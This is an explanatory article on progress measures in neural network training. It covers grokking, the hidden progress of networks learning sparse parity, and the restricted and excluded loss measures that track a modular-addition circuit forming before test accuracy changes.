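# Progress measures: tracking the formation of a circuit during training before test accuracy changes

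## What progress measures are and why accuracy can hide learning

A progress measure is a number that researchers compute from a neural network during training to track a capability as it forms, before the network's performance shows it. Barak, Edelman and colleagues introduced the term in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022). Such measures are useful because some networks show no improvement on a task for thousands of training steps and then solve it almost at once. In a few small networks that researchers have since taken apart, a good deal of learning had happened during the flat stretch, but the usual scores missed it.

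### Training, loss and circuits

A neural network computes its output through many simple arithmetic operations that depend on adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, an algorithm runs the network on examples with known answers, computes a loss (a number that grows as the network's answers get worse) and adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. Researchers usually save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let them later examine the network as it was when each copy was saved.

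Researchers train a network on one set of examples, the training set, and hold back others as a test set, which many papers call a validation set. A network with enough weights can store the answers to its training examples, so researchers need unseen examples to tell whether it has learned the rule behind the answers.

The network produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the network's answer is the one with the highest logit. Accuracy is the share of examples the network answers correctly. The most common loss, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer, averaged over examples. The loss is zero when the network is certain and right, and large when the network is confident and wrong. Many training runs also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights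 slightly at every step, so a weight stays large only if training on the loss keeps enlarging it.

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single numbers in an arithmetic problem) and processes them in layers. Within a layer, several attention heads move information between token positions, and each head computes how much to draw from each position. A circuit is the part of a network, including its connections, that carries out a particular algorithm. Researchers test a claimed circuit by ablation, which means removing or replacing part of the computation and seeing which abilities get worse.

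### Grokking

The standard example of a long flat stretch comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022), in which researchers at OpenAI trained a small transformer, with two layers and about 400,000 weights, to fill in the missing entries of arithmetic tables. One table was division modulo 97, where the numbers run from 0 to 96 and wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no information about its digits or order. It trained on half of the table and had to predict the rest.

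Training accuracy became nearly perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely moved until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to catch up. Power and colleagues called this pattern grokking, in which a network generalizes to unseen examples long after it has fitted the training examples.

A network can fit its training data perfectly without learning the rule behind it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) gives a small example in addition modulo 5. Suppose the training set holds only 1+2=3, 1+4=0 and 3+4=2. A lookup table of these three answers and the rule of addition both have zero training error, but only the rule gives the correct answer to 2+4, which is 1. A network can therefore switch from one solution to the other without any change in training accuracy.

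The length of the delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues found that training and test accuracy rose more or less together with larger training sets, but the delay grew quickly as the sets got smaller. When they trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the entries in a table of permutations of five objects, removing another one per cent of the data lengthened the median time to generalization by 40 to 50 per cent. Weight decay helped more than any other change they tried, and more than halved the data needed compared with most of the alternatives. The million-step run didn't use weight decay because the team wanted to show how late generalization can begin.

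Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, later induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in models other than neural networks, including linear regression. It is much less clear whether grokking matters for large language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, note that grokking appears almost exclusively in closed settings such as arithmetic tables, and that nobody has shown that its quantitative lessons apply to large-scale training on text.

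### Waves and parities

Several of the best-understood tasks rely on the Fourier decomposition, which rewrites a function as a sum of simple building blocks. If the numbers 0 to 96 are arranged around a circle and each is given a value, the list of values is always a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles around the circle. The decomposition gives the strength of each wave, and a list that looks patternless may need only a few of them. For strings of bits, written as +1 and −1, the building blocks are parities. A parity is the product of a chosen set of bits, so it is +1 if an even number of those bits are −1 and −1 if an odd number are. The majority vote of three bits, for instance, equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2, a sum of four parities. Over random strings, any two different parities have zero correlation, so researchers can compute the strength of each one separately.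 This also makes parities hard to learn, because a guess that includes all but one of the right bits correlates with the answer no better than a random guess does.

### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest. Suppose a task has two possible answers and all test examples behave alike. Early in training, the correct logit is 4 below the wrong one. Later it is 0.1 below, and a little later it is 0.1 above.

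| Correct logit minus wrong logit | Probability of correct answer | Loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 4.02 | 0% |
| −0.1 | 47.5% | 0.74 | 0% |
| +0.1 | 52.5% | 0.64 | 100% |

The loss falls from 4.02 to 0.74 between the top two rows, while accuracy stays at zero. Accuracy then jumps to 100% between the bottom two rows, although the loss falls by only 0.10. Nearly all of the improvement in loss happens before accuracy changes. On real test sets, accuracy rises more gradually because the model starts getting different examples right at different times, but the more similar the examples are, the sharper the jump.

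This simple point has caused a long argument about language models. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of the reported jumps come from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, and the grader gives credit only if all L tokens are right. If errors are independent, accuracy is roughly p^L. For a ten-token answer, let p rise from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9. Accuracy goes from 0.1 per cent to 3 per cent to 35 per cent, which looks like a sudden arrival. The expected number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), goes from 5 to 3 to 1, which looks like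 nothing in particular. (Errors are not really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but the curves match the published ones well enough.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" reports that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tasks, appeared under two scores. One gives a point only when the correct option has the highest probability, and the other only when the output matches the target exactly. Rescoring outputs of Google's LaMDA models with the Brier score, which measures the squared distance between the model's probabilities and the right answer, removed the jumps in performance. Small test sets also made improvement look sudden. A model that is right once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred questions, and with more test questions even the smallest GPT-3 models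 did arithmetic above chance.

Schaeffer and colleagues compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints of a single run, but the same arithmetic applies over training time. If an underlying score rises smoothly past a threshold, results on a benchmark that records only whether the score has passed that threshold will jump.

That shows that a jump can be an artefact of scoring, but not that every jump is. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested the claim on checkpoints saved during training, using two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Accuracy, the probability on the correct answer and the Brier score all began to improve abruptly once the model's general training loss fell below a certain level, although the last two are continuous. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), disputes how Schaeffer and colleagues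 counted jumps across BIG-Bench, because four models scoring 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent would fall below their cut-off for emergence, even though most readers would call that a jump. Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of score explains some of the reported cases but not others.

Researchers should check the test loss before calling progress hidden. If test loss falls steadily while accuracy stays at zero, the progress is already visible in the training log, and they can detect it without examining the network's internals.

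In grokking, test loss can hide learning just as accuracy does. During the accuracy plateau in Power and colleagues' division run, test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 113. Test loss stayed flat for some 8,000 steps while, by their analysis, the network was building the circuit that later solved the task. Barak and colleagues likewise describe progress in learning parities that appears in neither loss nor error. In these cases, replacing accuracy with loss is not enough, and evidence of learning has to come from inside the network.

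### Two definitions

Researchers disagree about what a progress measure has to do. Barak and colleagues define it as a single number, computed from the state of training (in practice the weights), that predicts how long the network will take to succeed. Nanda and colleagues borrow the term but instead require that their measures precede the sudden transition, have a causal link to it, and vary more smoothly than it does.

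Barak and colleagues' earlier definition requires a progress measure to predict the transition and doesn't mention causes. Nanda and colleagues require a causal link to the transition but not the ability to predict it, and they concede that their own measures cannot predict when it will happen. Read strictly, Barak and colleagues' definition would exclude the best-known progress measures in the field.

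Without the requirement of a causal link, a simple count of training steps would qualify as a progress measure. It rises smoothly before every transition, and in a batch of runs that all succeed at around the same step, it would even predict the time remaining. The same concern applies to any quantity that drifts steadily in one direction during training, as many do.

Barez and colleagues define a progress measure more loosely than either definition above, as a number defined on the network's internals that varies continuously as a mechanism forms. They add that researchers typically derive the number from the finished mechanism, then go back and compute it on saved checkpoints. This definition is the most useful one for comparing cases because it assumes neither prediction nor causation, so both still have to be established.

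### Five questions for every case

1. **What is measured?** Some measures need only the weights. Others use internal activations, the logits, or the loss of a network from which researchers have removed some part.

2. **Must researchers know the finished circuit?** Restricted and excluded loss, the two measures of Nanda and colleagues, keep or delete the few waves that the trained network relies on, and the team identified those waves by analysing the network after training. A measure of this kind can explain a run afterwards, which is a different service from giving warning while the run is under way.

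3. **How long is the lead time?** This is the number of training steps between the measure's signal and the change in test performance. It depends partly on convention: Zhao points out that moving the accuracy threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 can alter the reported delay in grokking.

4. **Did anyone intervene during training?** Ablating a circuit in a finished network shows that the network needs it at that checkpoint. As Barez and colleagues stress, it does not show that the formation of the circuit brought the capability about. For that, someone has to block the circuit, or supply it early, while training is still going on, and see whether the capability moves with it.

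5. **Does the measure stay quiet in runs that never generalize?** A signal in such a run is a false alarm. Barak and colleagues made one comparison of this sort, between a network learning a parity and a network training on noise. The tables of Power and colleagues offer another natural control: on x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, their networks memorized the training entries and never generalized within the allotted steps, even with 95 per cent of the table to learn from. A measure that climbs just as steeply in a run like that is little better than the step counter.

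## Sparse parity: progress in the weights while error stays at chance

Barak and colleagues developed the idea of a progress measure using a task called sparse parity. Each input is a string of n random bits, written as +1 and −1. Before training, the researchers choose k of the n positions at random and fix them. The label is the product of the bits at those k positions. The network receives only the strings and labels, so it has to learn which positions determine the label.

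With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. In principle, about twenty examples would usually be enough to identify the right one, because each example rules out roughly half of the remaining wrong triples. The difficulty is computational, because a nearly right triple is no more correlated with the label than a completely wrong one. Any method that uses only noisy estimates of correlations needs on the order of n^k of them, hardly fewer than it would take to try every subset. Ordinary gradient training faces essentially the same limit.

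When the labels are clean, a computer can solve the task quickly as a system of equations. The networks don't seem to use this method. Barak and colleagues flipped up to 49 per cent of the training labels at random, which makes the method fail, and the networks still learned the right positions.

In the main experiments, every training step used fresh examples. Loss and error on new strings both stayed flat for a long time and then dropped. This plateau was not grokking, because there was no fixed training set to memorize.

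### Many networks, and no lucky runs

The plateau does not depend on one network design. Barak and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with wave-shaped or zigzag responses, small transformers, and networks that multiply several weighted sums together. They varied the loss, the random starting weights and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024 examples per step. For strings of 10, 20 or 30 bits with two to four hidden positions, all fifteen of their main configurations reached 100 per cent accuracy within 100,000 steps. The bar for success was modest, since only a fifth of 25 trials had to succeed at one or more of four learning rates. The transformers were less robust and needed larger batches and a different optimizer.

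On these small problems, the number of steps grew as n^O(k), meaning a power of n whose exponent is at most proportional to k. This is evidence against training being a blind search through the space of weights, which should take time exponential in n, however few bits matter. But it doesn't rule out a blind search over subsets of k positions, which would also take about n^k steps.

The distribution of success times is better evidence against random search. If a search tried random triples out of 19,600, its single most likely time to succeed would be the first try, and about 50 in a million such searches would succeed then. Barak and colleagues ran a million training runs, and none succeeded anywhere near the start. When they restarted training from the same initial weights with different random examples, the runs took similar times. The starting weights largely determined how long a run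 took, and the random examples mattered much less.

Another test varied the network's width. If every neuron were searching independently, a network with a thousand times as many neurons should finish about a thousand times sooner. In tests of widths up to three million neurons, with 1,000 runs per setting, the speed-up levelled off far short of that.

### How the gradient singles out the hidden bits

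If training isn't searching at random, progress must be accumulating during the plateau. Barak and colleagues traced this progress to the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss changes as that weight increases. Each training step moves the weights against a noisy estimate of the population gradient, the average gradient over all possible inputs.

A single neuron that outputs the weighted sum of the bits when that sum is positive, and zero otherwise, cannot compute a parity. But if all its weights start at 1, its gradient already indicates the hidden positions.

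Suppose we use the correlation loss, which is −y times the output, where y is the label. The gradient for the weight on bit xᵢ is then the average of −y·xᵢ, counting only strings on which the neuron is active. When all weights are 1, the neuron is active on strings with more +1s than −1s, so its on-off state is a majority vote of the bits.

The label y is the product of the k hidden bits. If xᵢ is one of them, multiplying y by xᵢ removes xᵢ from the product, because xᵢ² = 1, and leaves a parity of k − 1 bits. If xᵢ is irrelevant, the multiplication gives a parity of k + 1 bits. The size of the gradient therefore depends on the coefficients of these parities in the Fourier decomposition of a majority vote.

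In a majority vote over n bits, a parity of k − 1 bits is stronger than one of k + 1 bits when k is even and much smaller than n. Formulas in "Hidden Progress in Deep Learning" give a ratio of (n − k)/(k − 1). For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient is about 0.00115 on each hidden bit and 0.00007 on each of the others, a ratio of nearly 16. Barak and colleagues call this difference a Fourier gap. A function has a gap of γ at the hidden set if every parity made by dropping one hidden bit is at least γ stronger than every parity made by adding one irrelevant bit.

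The plateau is long because the pull on a hidden bit is small compared with the random error in the gradient. With 32 examples per batch, that error is about 0.125 in each entry, roughly a hundred times the pull. But the pull has the same direction at every step, so after t steps it adds up to 0.00115t, while the errors partly cancel and add up to only about 0.125√t. If the weights stay close enough to their starting values that the gradient doesn't change much, the two totals are equal after about 12,000 steps. From then on, the weights on the hidden bits move clearly further than the rest.

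This fits the evidence against random search. A run cannot finish very early because the pull takes time to add up. The starting weights matter because they set the size of the pull, whereas noise from individual batches tends to average out.

### Why the error stays near 50 per cent

To explain why the error does not fall as the hidden weights grow, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealized network, the disjoint-PolyNet, whose training they could follow exactly. It splits the bits into k equal groups, with one hidden bit in each. The network computes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the k sums together.

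Under the correlation loss, the population gradient is zero on every irrelevant weight, so those weights never move. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other k − 1 relevant weights. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, the three relevant weights stay equal, and each obeys

dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

The weight doubles by t = 0.5, reaches 10 at t = 0.9 and 100 at t = 0.99, and goes to infinity at t = 1. Growth accelerates because each relevant weight makes the others grow faster as it increases.

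The error depends on how w compares with everything else in its group. Suppose each group has 101 bits. The 100 irrelevant bits, each with weight 1, add up to a random total whose typical size is 10. When w is 2, this total usually swamps the hidden bit, and the sign of the group's sum is close to a coin toss. The final answer multiplies three such signs, which makes matters worse, since one wrong sign flips the answer. If p is the chance that the irrelevant total is smaller in size than w, the error is ½ − ½p³. Treating the irrelevant total as a bell curve gives these values:

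| Time t | Relevant weight w | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 7% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 0% |

Halfway through the run, the relevant weights have doubled and the error has fallen by about a fifth of a percentage point. The error doesn't reach 49 per cent until t = 0.71, or t = 0.97 with 10,001 bits per group.

Barak and colleagues proved the general version for k of 3 or more. As the groups grow, the share of training time the network spends with error of at least 49 per cent approaches 1. The remaining share shrinks at least as fast as m^(1 − k/2), or 1/√m for k = 3, where m is the number of bits per group.

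This theorem applies to error, not loss. In the idealized network, the expected correlation loss is −w³, which falls from −1 to −8 in the first half of the run, so measuring it exactly would reveal the progress. The evidence for the stronger claim, that loss also hides the progress, comes from the experiments with ordinary networks. Even in those experiments, networks with 1,000 neurons and a polynomial response were an exception. They showed no plateau, and their error began to fall almost at once.

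### What the theory leaves out

For ordinary networks with one hidden layer, Barak and colleagues proved that training finds the hidden bits, but only under much narrower conditions than in their experiments. Every starting weight has to be +1 or −1, k has to be even, and each batch needs on the order of n^k examples. With batches that large, a single step is enough to reveal the hidden bits. The proof keeps the first layer fixed after that step, so it doesn't involve gradual accumulation over many steps.

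Training succeeded in experiments with batches as small as one example and with the usual uniform or Gaussian starting weights. Proving that it works in those cases would require guaranteeing a Fourier gap for functions other than the majority vote, which the team left as an open problem. Instead, they computed some gaps for short strings by going through every possible input. Gaps comparable to that of the majority vote were reasonably common with uniform and Gaussian starting weights. In a neuron with a sine-wave response, the gap also tended to widen during training, which the theory doesn't explain.

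Later theory has reduced the amount of data needed but still relies on large batches. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) gives a proof for a variant of gradient descent that uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The proof lowers the number of examples needed from the order of n^(k+1) to n^(k−1), and assumes batches of about n^(k−1). The disjoint-PolyNet has a convergence proof for every batch size, but its architecture is artificial and the proof requires a specially chosen learning rate.

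### Weight movement as a progress measure

The accumulation argument suggests a simple measure. Barak and colleagues took the difference between the current weights and the starting weights and recorded its largest entry, ignoring signs:

ρ = max over i of |wᵢ(t) − wᵢ(0)|.

For a network with a hidden layer, the maximum is taken over all first-layer weights. Computing it requires the starting and current checkpoints, but not knowledge of which bits the parity depends on. In plots made with that knowledge, the relevant weights gradually separated from the rest, and the loss changed only once they were larger than all the irrelevant ones.

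Barak and colleagues plotted ρ for a network learning a parity and for one training on pure noise. The two curves looked clearly different, although both should rise. Under noise, each weight takes a random walk, and the largest displacement among many random walks grows roughly as the square root of time. A consistent pull makes the displacement grow in proportion to time. The useful information is therefore in the shape of the curve. If a researcher only checked whether ρ had passed a fixed value, a long enough run on noise could cause a false alarm.

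The comparison is also shown only as a plot. The team did not try to characterize how ρ behaves or set a threshold at which it would count as a signal, so there is no figure for how many steps of warning it gives. Their formal definition requires only that a progress measure carry some statistical information about the time remaining, not that it forecast that time accurately. The evidence is good for their main purpose, which was to show that training is not a memoryless search. It is much weaker for using ρ as a warning signal, since Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, found that parameter movement levels off early in training on a different parity task.

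None of these experiments changed ρ to test whether the transition would move with it. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to an intervention in *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*. They trained a teacher network with 50,000 neurons on a parity of 6 bits among 100 and saved checkpoints. They then trained a student network with only 100 neurons to copy the outputs of one intermediate checkpoint for a million steps, and after that to copy the finished teacher.

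The team tried checkpoints from the beginning (9.7 million steps), middle (10.2 million) and end (10.8 million) of the teacher's transition. The student reached 100 per cent accuracy only with the middle checkpoint. At that stage the teacher's outputs correlated with each of the six hidden bits separately, so they gave the student a signal for learning individual bits, which true parity labels do not provide. These correlations faded as the teacher trained further.

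This is good evidence that a half-trained network can contain information about the hidden bits that helps another network learn faster. It is weaker evidence about the plateau, because the checkpoint that worked came from the middle of the transition, when accuracy was already rising. The checkpoint from the beginning did not have the same effect, so even if the teacher's weights had made progress by then, its outputs did not yet help the student much.

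### A sparse subnetwork overtakes a dense one

Sparse parity also produces grokking if the network trains repeatedly on a limited set of examples. Barak and colleagues found this with weight decay and intermediate amounts of data. Too little data prevented generalization, and too much weight decay prevented training. Researchers still use this version to test ways of shortening the delay before generalization. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025), for example, rescales the gradient.

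In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) used the grokking version to look at whole neurons instead of single weights. Their task had 3 hidden bits among 40, with 1,000 training examples and 100 test examples. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons from five random seeds.

At each point in training, they ranked the neurons by the size of their incoming weights and deleted them one by one, starting with the smallest. They kept the smallest set of neurons that still gave the same prediction as the full network on every input they checked, and called this the active subnetwork. The number of neurons in it, which they called effective sparsity, is itself a progress measure.

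That number fell by orders of magnitude when the network generalized. Before the transition, the predictions depended on a large, dense part of the network. Afterwards, six neurons were enough in three of the runs and eight in the other two. These sizes match two constructions that Merrill and colleagues wrote out by hand. In the eight-neuron construction, each neuron responds to one of the eight settings of the three hidden bits. They suspected that the trained networks had learned some version of these constructions, but didn't decode the neurons to check. A four-neuron construction also exists, but none of their runs produced one that small.

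Effective sparsity can be computed without a finished network, test data or knowledge of the hidden bits. It changed at the same time as test performance, so someone without a test set could use it to detect the transition but not to predict it.

Merrill and colleagues traced the six or eight neurons of the final subnetwork back through earlier checkpoints. They compared the average norm of these neurons (the overall size of a neuron's weights) with that of the remaining neurons and of a random set of equal size. All three averages were similar until slightly before the transition, when the norm of the future subnetwork grew rapidly and the others declined. Around the same time, the subnetwork alone began to reproduce the full network's predictions on the test examples, and the rest of the network became worse at doing so. The results also held with a tenth of the weight decay and with four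 hidden bits.

So this norm measure gives a short lead, but it requires the finished network, because nobody can say in advance which neurons to average. The choice of neurons also guarantees part of the result. The pruning method keeps neurons with large incoming weights, so the chosen neurons were bound to pull ahead of the others at some point, and a random comparison group doesn't correct for that. The informative part is when they pulled ahead, and how few of them there were. (The weight norm of the whole network would blur this pattern, since growth in a few neurons and decay in the others partly cancel.)

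Merrill and colleagues describe the transition as a competition between a dense subnetwork and a sparse one. They thought the growth in norm probably caused the sparse subnetwork to take over, but they did not test this by holding its neurons back or enlarging them early. They also doubted that the dense subnetwork only memorizes. In a separate experiment, a transformer learning modular addition scored above chance on unseen sums well before it grokked. Its accuracy matched the share of test sums it could answer by swapping the two numbers and recalling a training example. On division, where swapping doesn't work, accuracy before the transition was close to zero.

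Their norm curves don't necessarily contradict the gradual progress that Barak and colleagues reported, even though nothing distinguished the future subnetwork for most of the plateau. The two studies used different training conditions and measured different quantities. If a neuron has 40 incoming weights of equal size and the weights on the three hidden bits double, the largest weight movement shows the change plainly, but the norm of the incoming weights rises by only 11 per cent. A change of that size could easily be invisible in an average over several neurons, so a flat norm curve doesn't rule out that the weights on the hidden bits were already growing relative to the others.

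## Modular addition: restricted and excluded loss

Barak and colleagues' measure for parities tracks how far the weights have moved, but not what the network is computing. Nanda and colleagues' two measures, restricted loss and excluded loss, track how much of a known algorithm is present at each checkpoint. The first step is therefore to work out how a fully trained network adds numbers.

### The task and the network

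The network adds two numbers modulo 113. Each number from 0 to 112 is a separate token, and the input is two numbers followed by an equals sign. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible problems. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30 per cent of them, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

They trained a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons for 40,000 epochs. An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here is a single step because every step used the whole set. Weight decay was set to 1, which at their learning rate shrinks each weight by about 0.1 per cent per step. Without updates from the training loss to counter this, a weight halves in about 700 steps.

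The network grokked, with test accuracy rising to nearly 100 per cent only after around 10,000 epochs.

### Addition as rotation

After training, the network represents the number a, for a frequency k, as the point on a circle at angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. With k = 14, for example, adding 1 to a rotates the point by about 45 degrees. The network stores the point's coordinates, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b.

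To add the numbers, the network has to add the angles, which requires multiplication:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

Attention heads can compute these products. A head's attention to each number is a wave in a and b, and the information it copies is also a wave, so its output contains the product of two waves. The neurons then complete the calculation.

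The last step compares the sum with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This needs only a weighted sum of quantities the network has already computed. The result is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and smaller for every other c.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one, which scores 1. An answer that is off by 8, for example, scores 0.998 with k = 14, though it scores −0.990 with k = 35. The network adds the waves of five frequencies, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call its key frequencies. If all five had equal strength, the right answer would score 5 and the answer that is off by 8 would score about 1.4.

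### Evidence for the circuit

There are 56 distinct frequencies, since k and 113 − k give the same waves. The embedding table, which maps each input number to a vector, has appreciable strength at only six frequencies, and later parts of the network use five of those six. A sum of five cosines, each with one fitted coefficient, explains 95 per cent of the variance in the more than 1.4 million logits across all problems and candidate answers. Of the 512 neurons, 433 respond mostly to a single frequency.

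The ablations are stronger evidence, because a pattern in the weights might have no effect on the answers. Nanda and colleagues found that removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any of the other 51 did not raise it. When they kept only the key frequencies' parts of the logits, test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.24 × 10⁻⁸, so the rest of the logits slightly hurt performance even in the finished network.

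The same test worked on four more networks that differed only in their random seed:

| Seed | Key frequencies | Test loss | Key frequencies removed | Only key frequencies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.10 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

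A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of 4.73, so without their key frequencies these networks do worse than guessing. Few circuits in neural networks have evidence this strong behind them. But the key frequencies differ between runs, and none appears in more than two of the five.

### How to compute the two measures

Both measures repeat these ablations on earlier checkpoints. To compute restricted loss, researchers:

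1. Run the checkpoint on all 12,769 problems and record the logits.
2. Take the logits for each candidate answer as a 113 × 113 table, with a along one side and b along the other, and rewrite the table as a sum of waves in a and b.
3. Keep the constant term and the twenty terms that make up cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) at the five key frequencies, and set everything else to zero.
4. Turn the waves back into logits and compute the loss.

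For excluded loss, they instead remove the key frequencies in the third step and keep everything else. They then compute the loss on the training problems only.

Restricted loss estimates how well the circuit would generalize if nothing interfered with it, so it is measured on unseen problems and compared with ordinary test loss. Excluded loss is measured on training problems, where the network can also rely on memorized answers. Memorization spreads over many frequencies, so removing five of them raises the loss only slightly early in training. As the network comes to depend on the circuit instead, the same removal raises the loss more and more. Excluded loss would be nearly useless on unseen problems, because a network without its circuit cannot answer them and the loss would be high throughout training.

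### A worked example with five numbers

Suppose a network adds modulo 5 and was not trained on 1 + 2. Its circuit uses one frequency, k = 1, with strength s, so it adds s·cos(2π(3 − c)/5) to the logit of each answer c. The right answer, 3, gets s. The answers 2 and 4 get 0.31s each, and 0 and 1 get −0.81s each. Memorization of other problems also adds 4 to the logit of the wrong answer 0.

| Strength s | Logit of right answer 3 | Logit of wrong answer 0 | Ordinary loss | Restricted loss | Network's answer |
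|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.07 | 1.61 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.19 | 2.41 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.38 | 1.10 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 2.21 | 2.21 | 2.21 | 0.90 | 0.39 | tie |
| 3 | 3.00 | 1.57 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 3 |

Restricted loss leaves out the interference. It starts at 1.61, the loss from guessing evenly among five answers, and falls to 0.39 before the circuit is strong enough to change the network's answer. By then it has made three quarters of its possible improvement, but accuracy on this problem is still zero.

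Ordinary loss also falls steadily in the example, but test loss stayed flat in the real network. To keep ordinary loss at 4.07 while s rises from 0 to 1, the interference in the example would have to grow from 4 to about 5.8. So in the real run, something in the logits outside the key frequencies must have been cancelling the circuit's gains on unseen problems.

Excluded loss is the loss on training problems with the circuit's contribution removed. Suppose the network has memorized the answer to one training problem, which adds 4 to the correct logit, and the circuit has not yet formed. Training loss is 0.07, and so is excluded loss, since there is no circuit to remove. Later, the memorized contribution has shrunk to 1 and the circuit has grown to a strength of 3.4. Training loss is still 0.07, but excluded loss is now 0.90. The network gives the same answer with the same confidence, but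 it now relies mostly on the circuit instead of memorization.

A rise in excluded loss is therefore evidence that the network now relies partly on the circuit and that the memorized part can no longer do the whole task alone. If the network had built the circuit and kept its memorized answers intact, excluded loss would have stayed low.

### Three phases of training

Nanda and colleagues used these curves to divide their main run into three phases:

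| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | rises | starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the memorization phase, the network fits the training problems without using the frequencies it will later depend on. During circuit formation, it shifts from memorization to the circuit, with no visible change in training or test loss. In the third phase, weight decay removes what is left of the memorized solution, and test loss drops. The weight norm falls gradually during circuit formation and sharply in the third phase.

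The lead time of excluded loss is thus about 8,000 epochs, more than half the time the network took to finish generalizing. However, Nanda and colleagues drew the boundaries between phases using the complete curves. Someone watching the run live would need to see excluded loss rise for a while before calling it a signal.

They also computed test accuracy with only the key frequencies kept in the network's output, and found that it improved before ordinary test accuracy did. This is perhaps the best single piece of evidence for hidden progress in grokking. At some checkpoints where the network still fails on unseen problems, removing the other frequencies from its output makes it do better, so whatever answers those problems must already be in the network.

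The researchers also tracked the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Here it measures how unevenly strength is divided among the frequencies in the network's weights. It is zero if all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 if a single frequency has all the strength. If five of 56 frequencies were equally strong and the others absent, it would be 1 − 5/56, or 0.91. Researchers can compute it without knowing which frequencies the network will use, but they have to know to look at frequencies.

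The Gini coefficient gives much less warning than excluded loss. It rose sharply only during cleanup, when test loss was already dropping. In the four other runs it rose slowly before that, but the sharp rise again coincided with the transition. The coefficient is therefore useful for tracking how the network discards all but a few waves, but it is a poor sign that the circuit is forming.

### Other seeds, sizes and training rules

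The four runs with other seeds went through the same three phases. Memorization was over by about epoch 1,400 in all five runs, but the later phases came at different times, so knowing when a network finished memorizing is not enough to tell when it will generalize.

Nanda and colleagues then varied the amount of training data. The networks grokked when trained on 30 to 50 per cent of the problems. They generalized at once when trained on 60 per cent or more, so there was no delay during which a progress measure could track the circuit forming. Networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent had not generalized after 40,000 epochs. Networks trained with a modulus of 53 needed five times the weight decay to grok. Those trained with a modulus of 401, where 30 per cent of the problems is more than 48,000, generalized immediately.

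Every network in these tests that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some version of the rotation circuit, including the two-layer networks. The fit was sometimes less close than in the main run. In one network trained on 80 per cent of the problems, the cosines of its two key frequencies explained only 64 per cent of the variance in the logits. The team also plotted excluded loss for a two-layer network, where it again changed fairly smoothly before test loss dropped.

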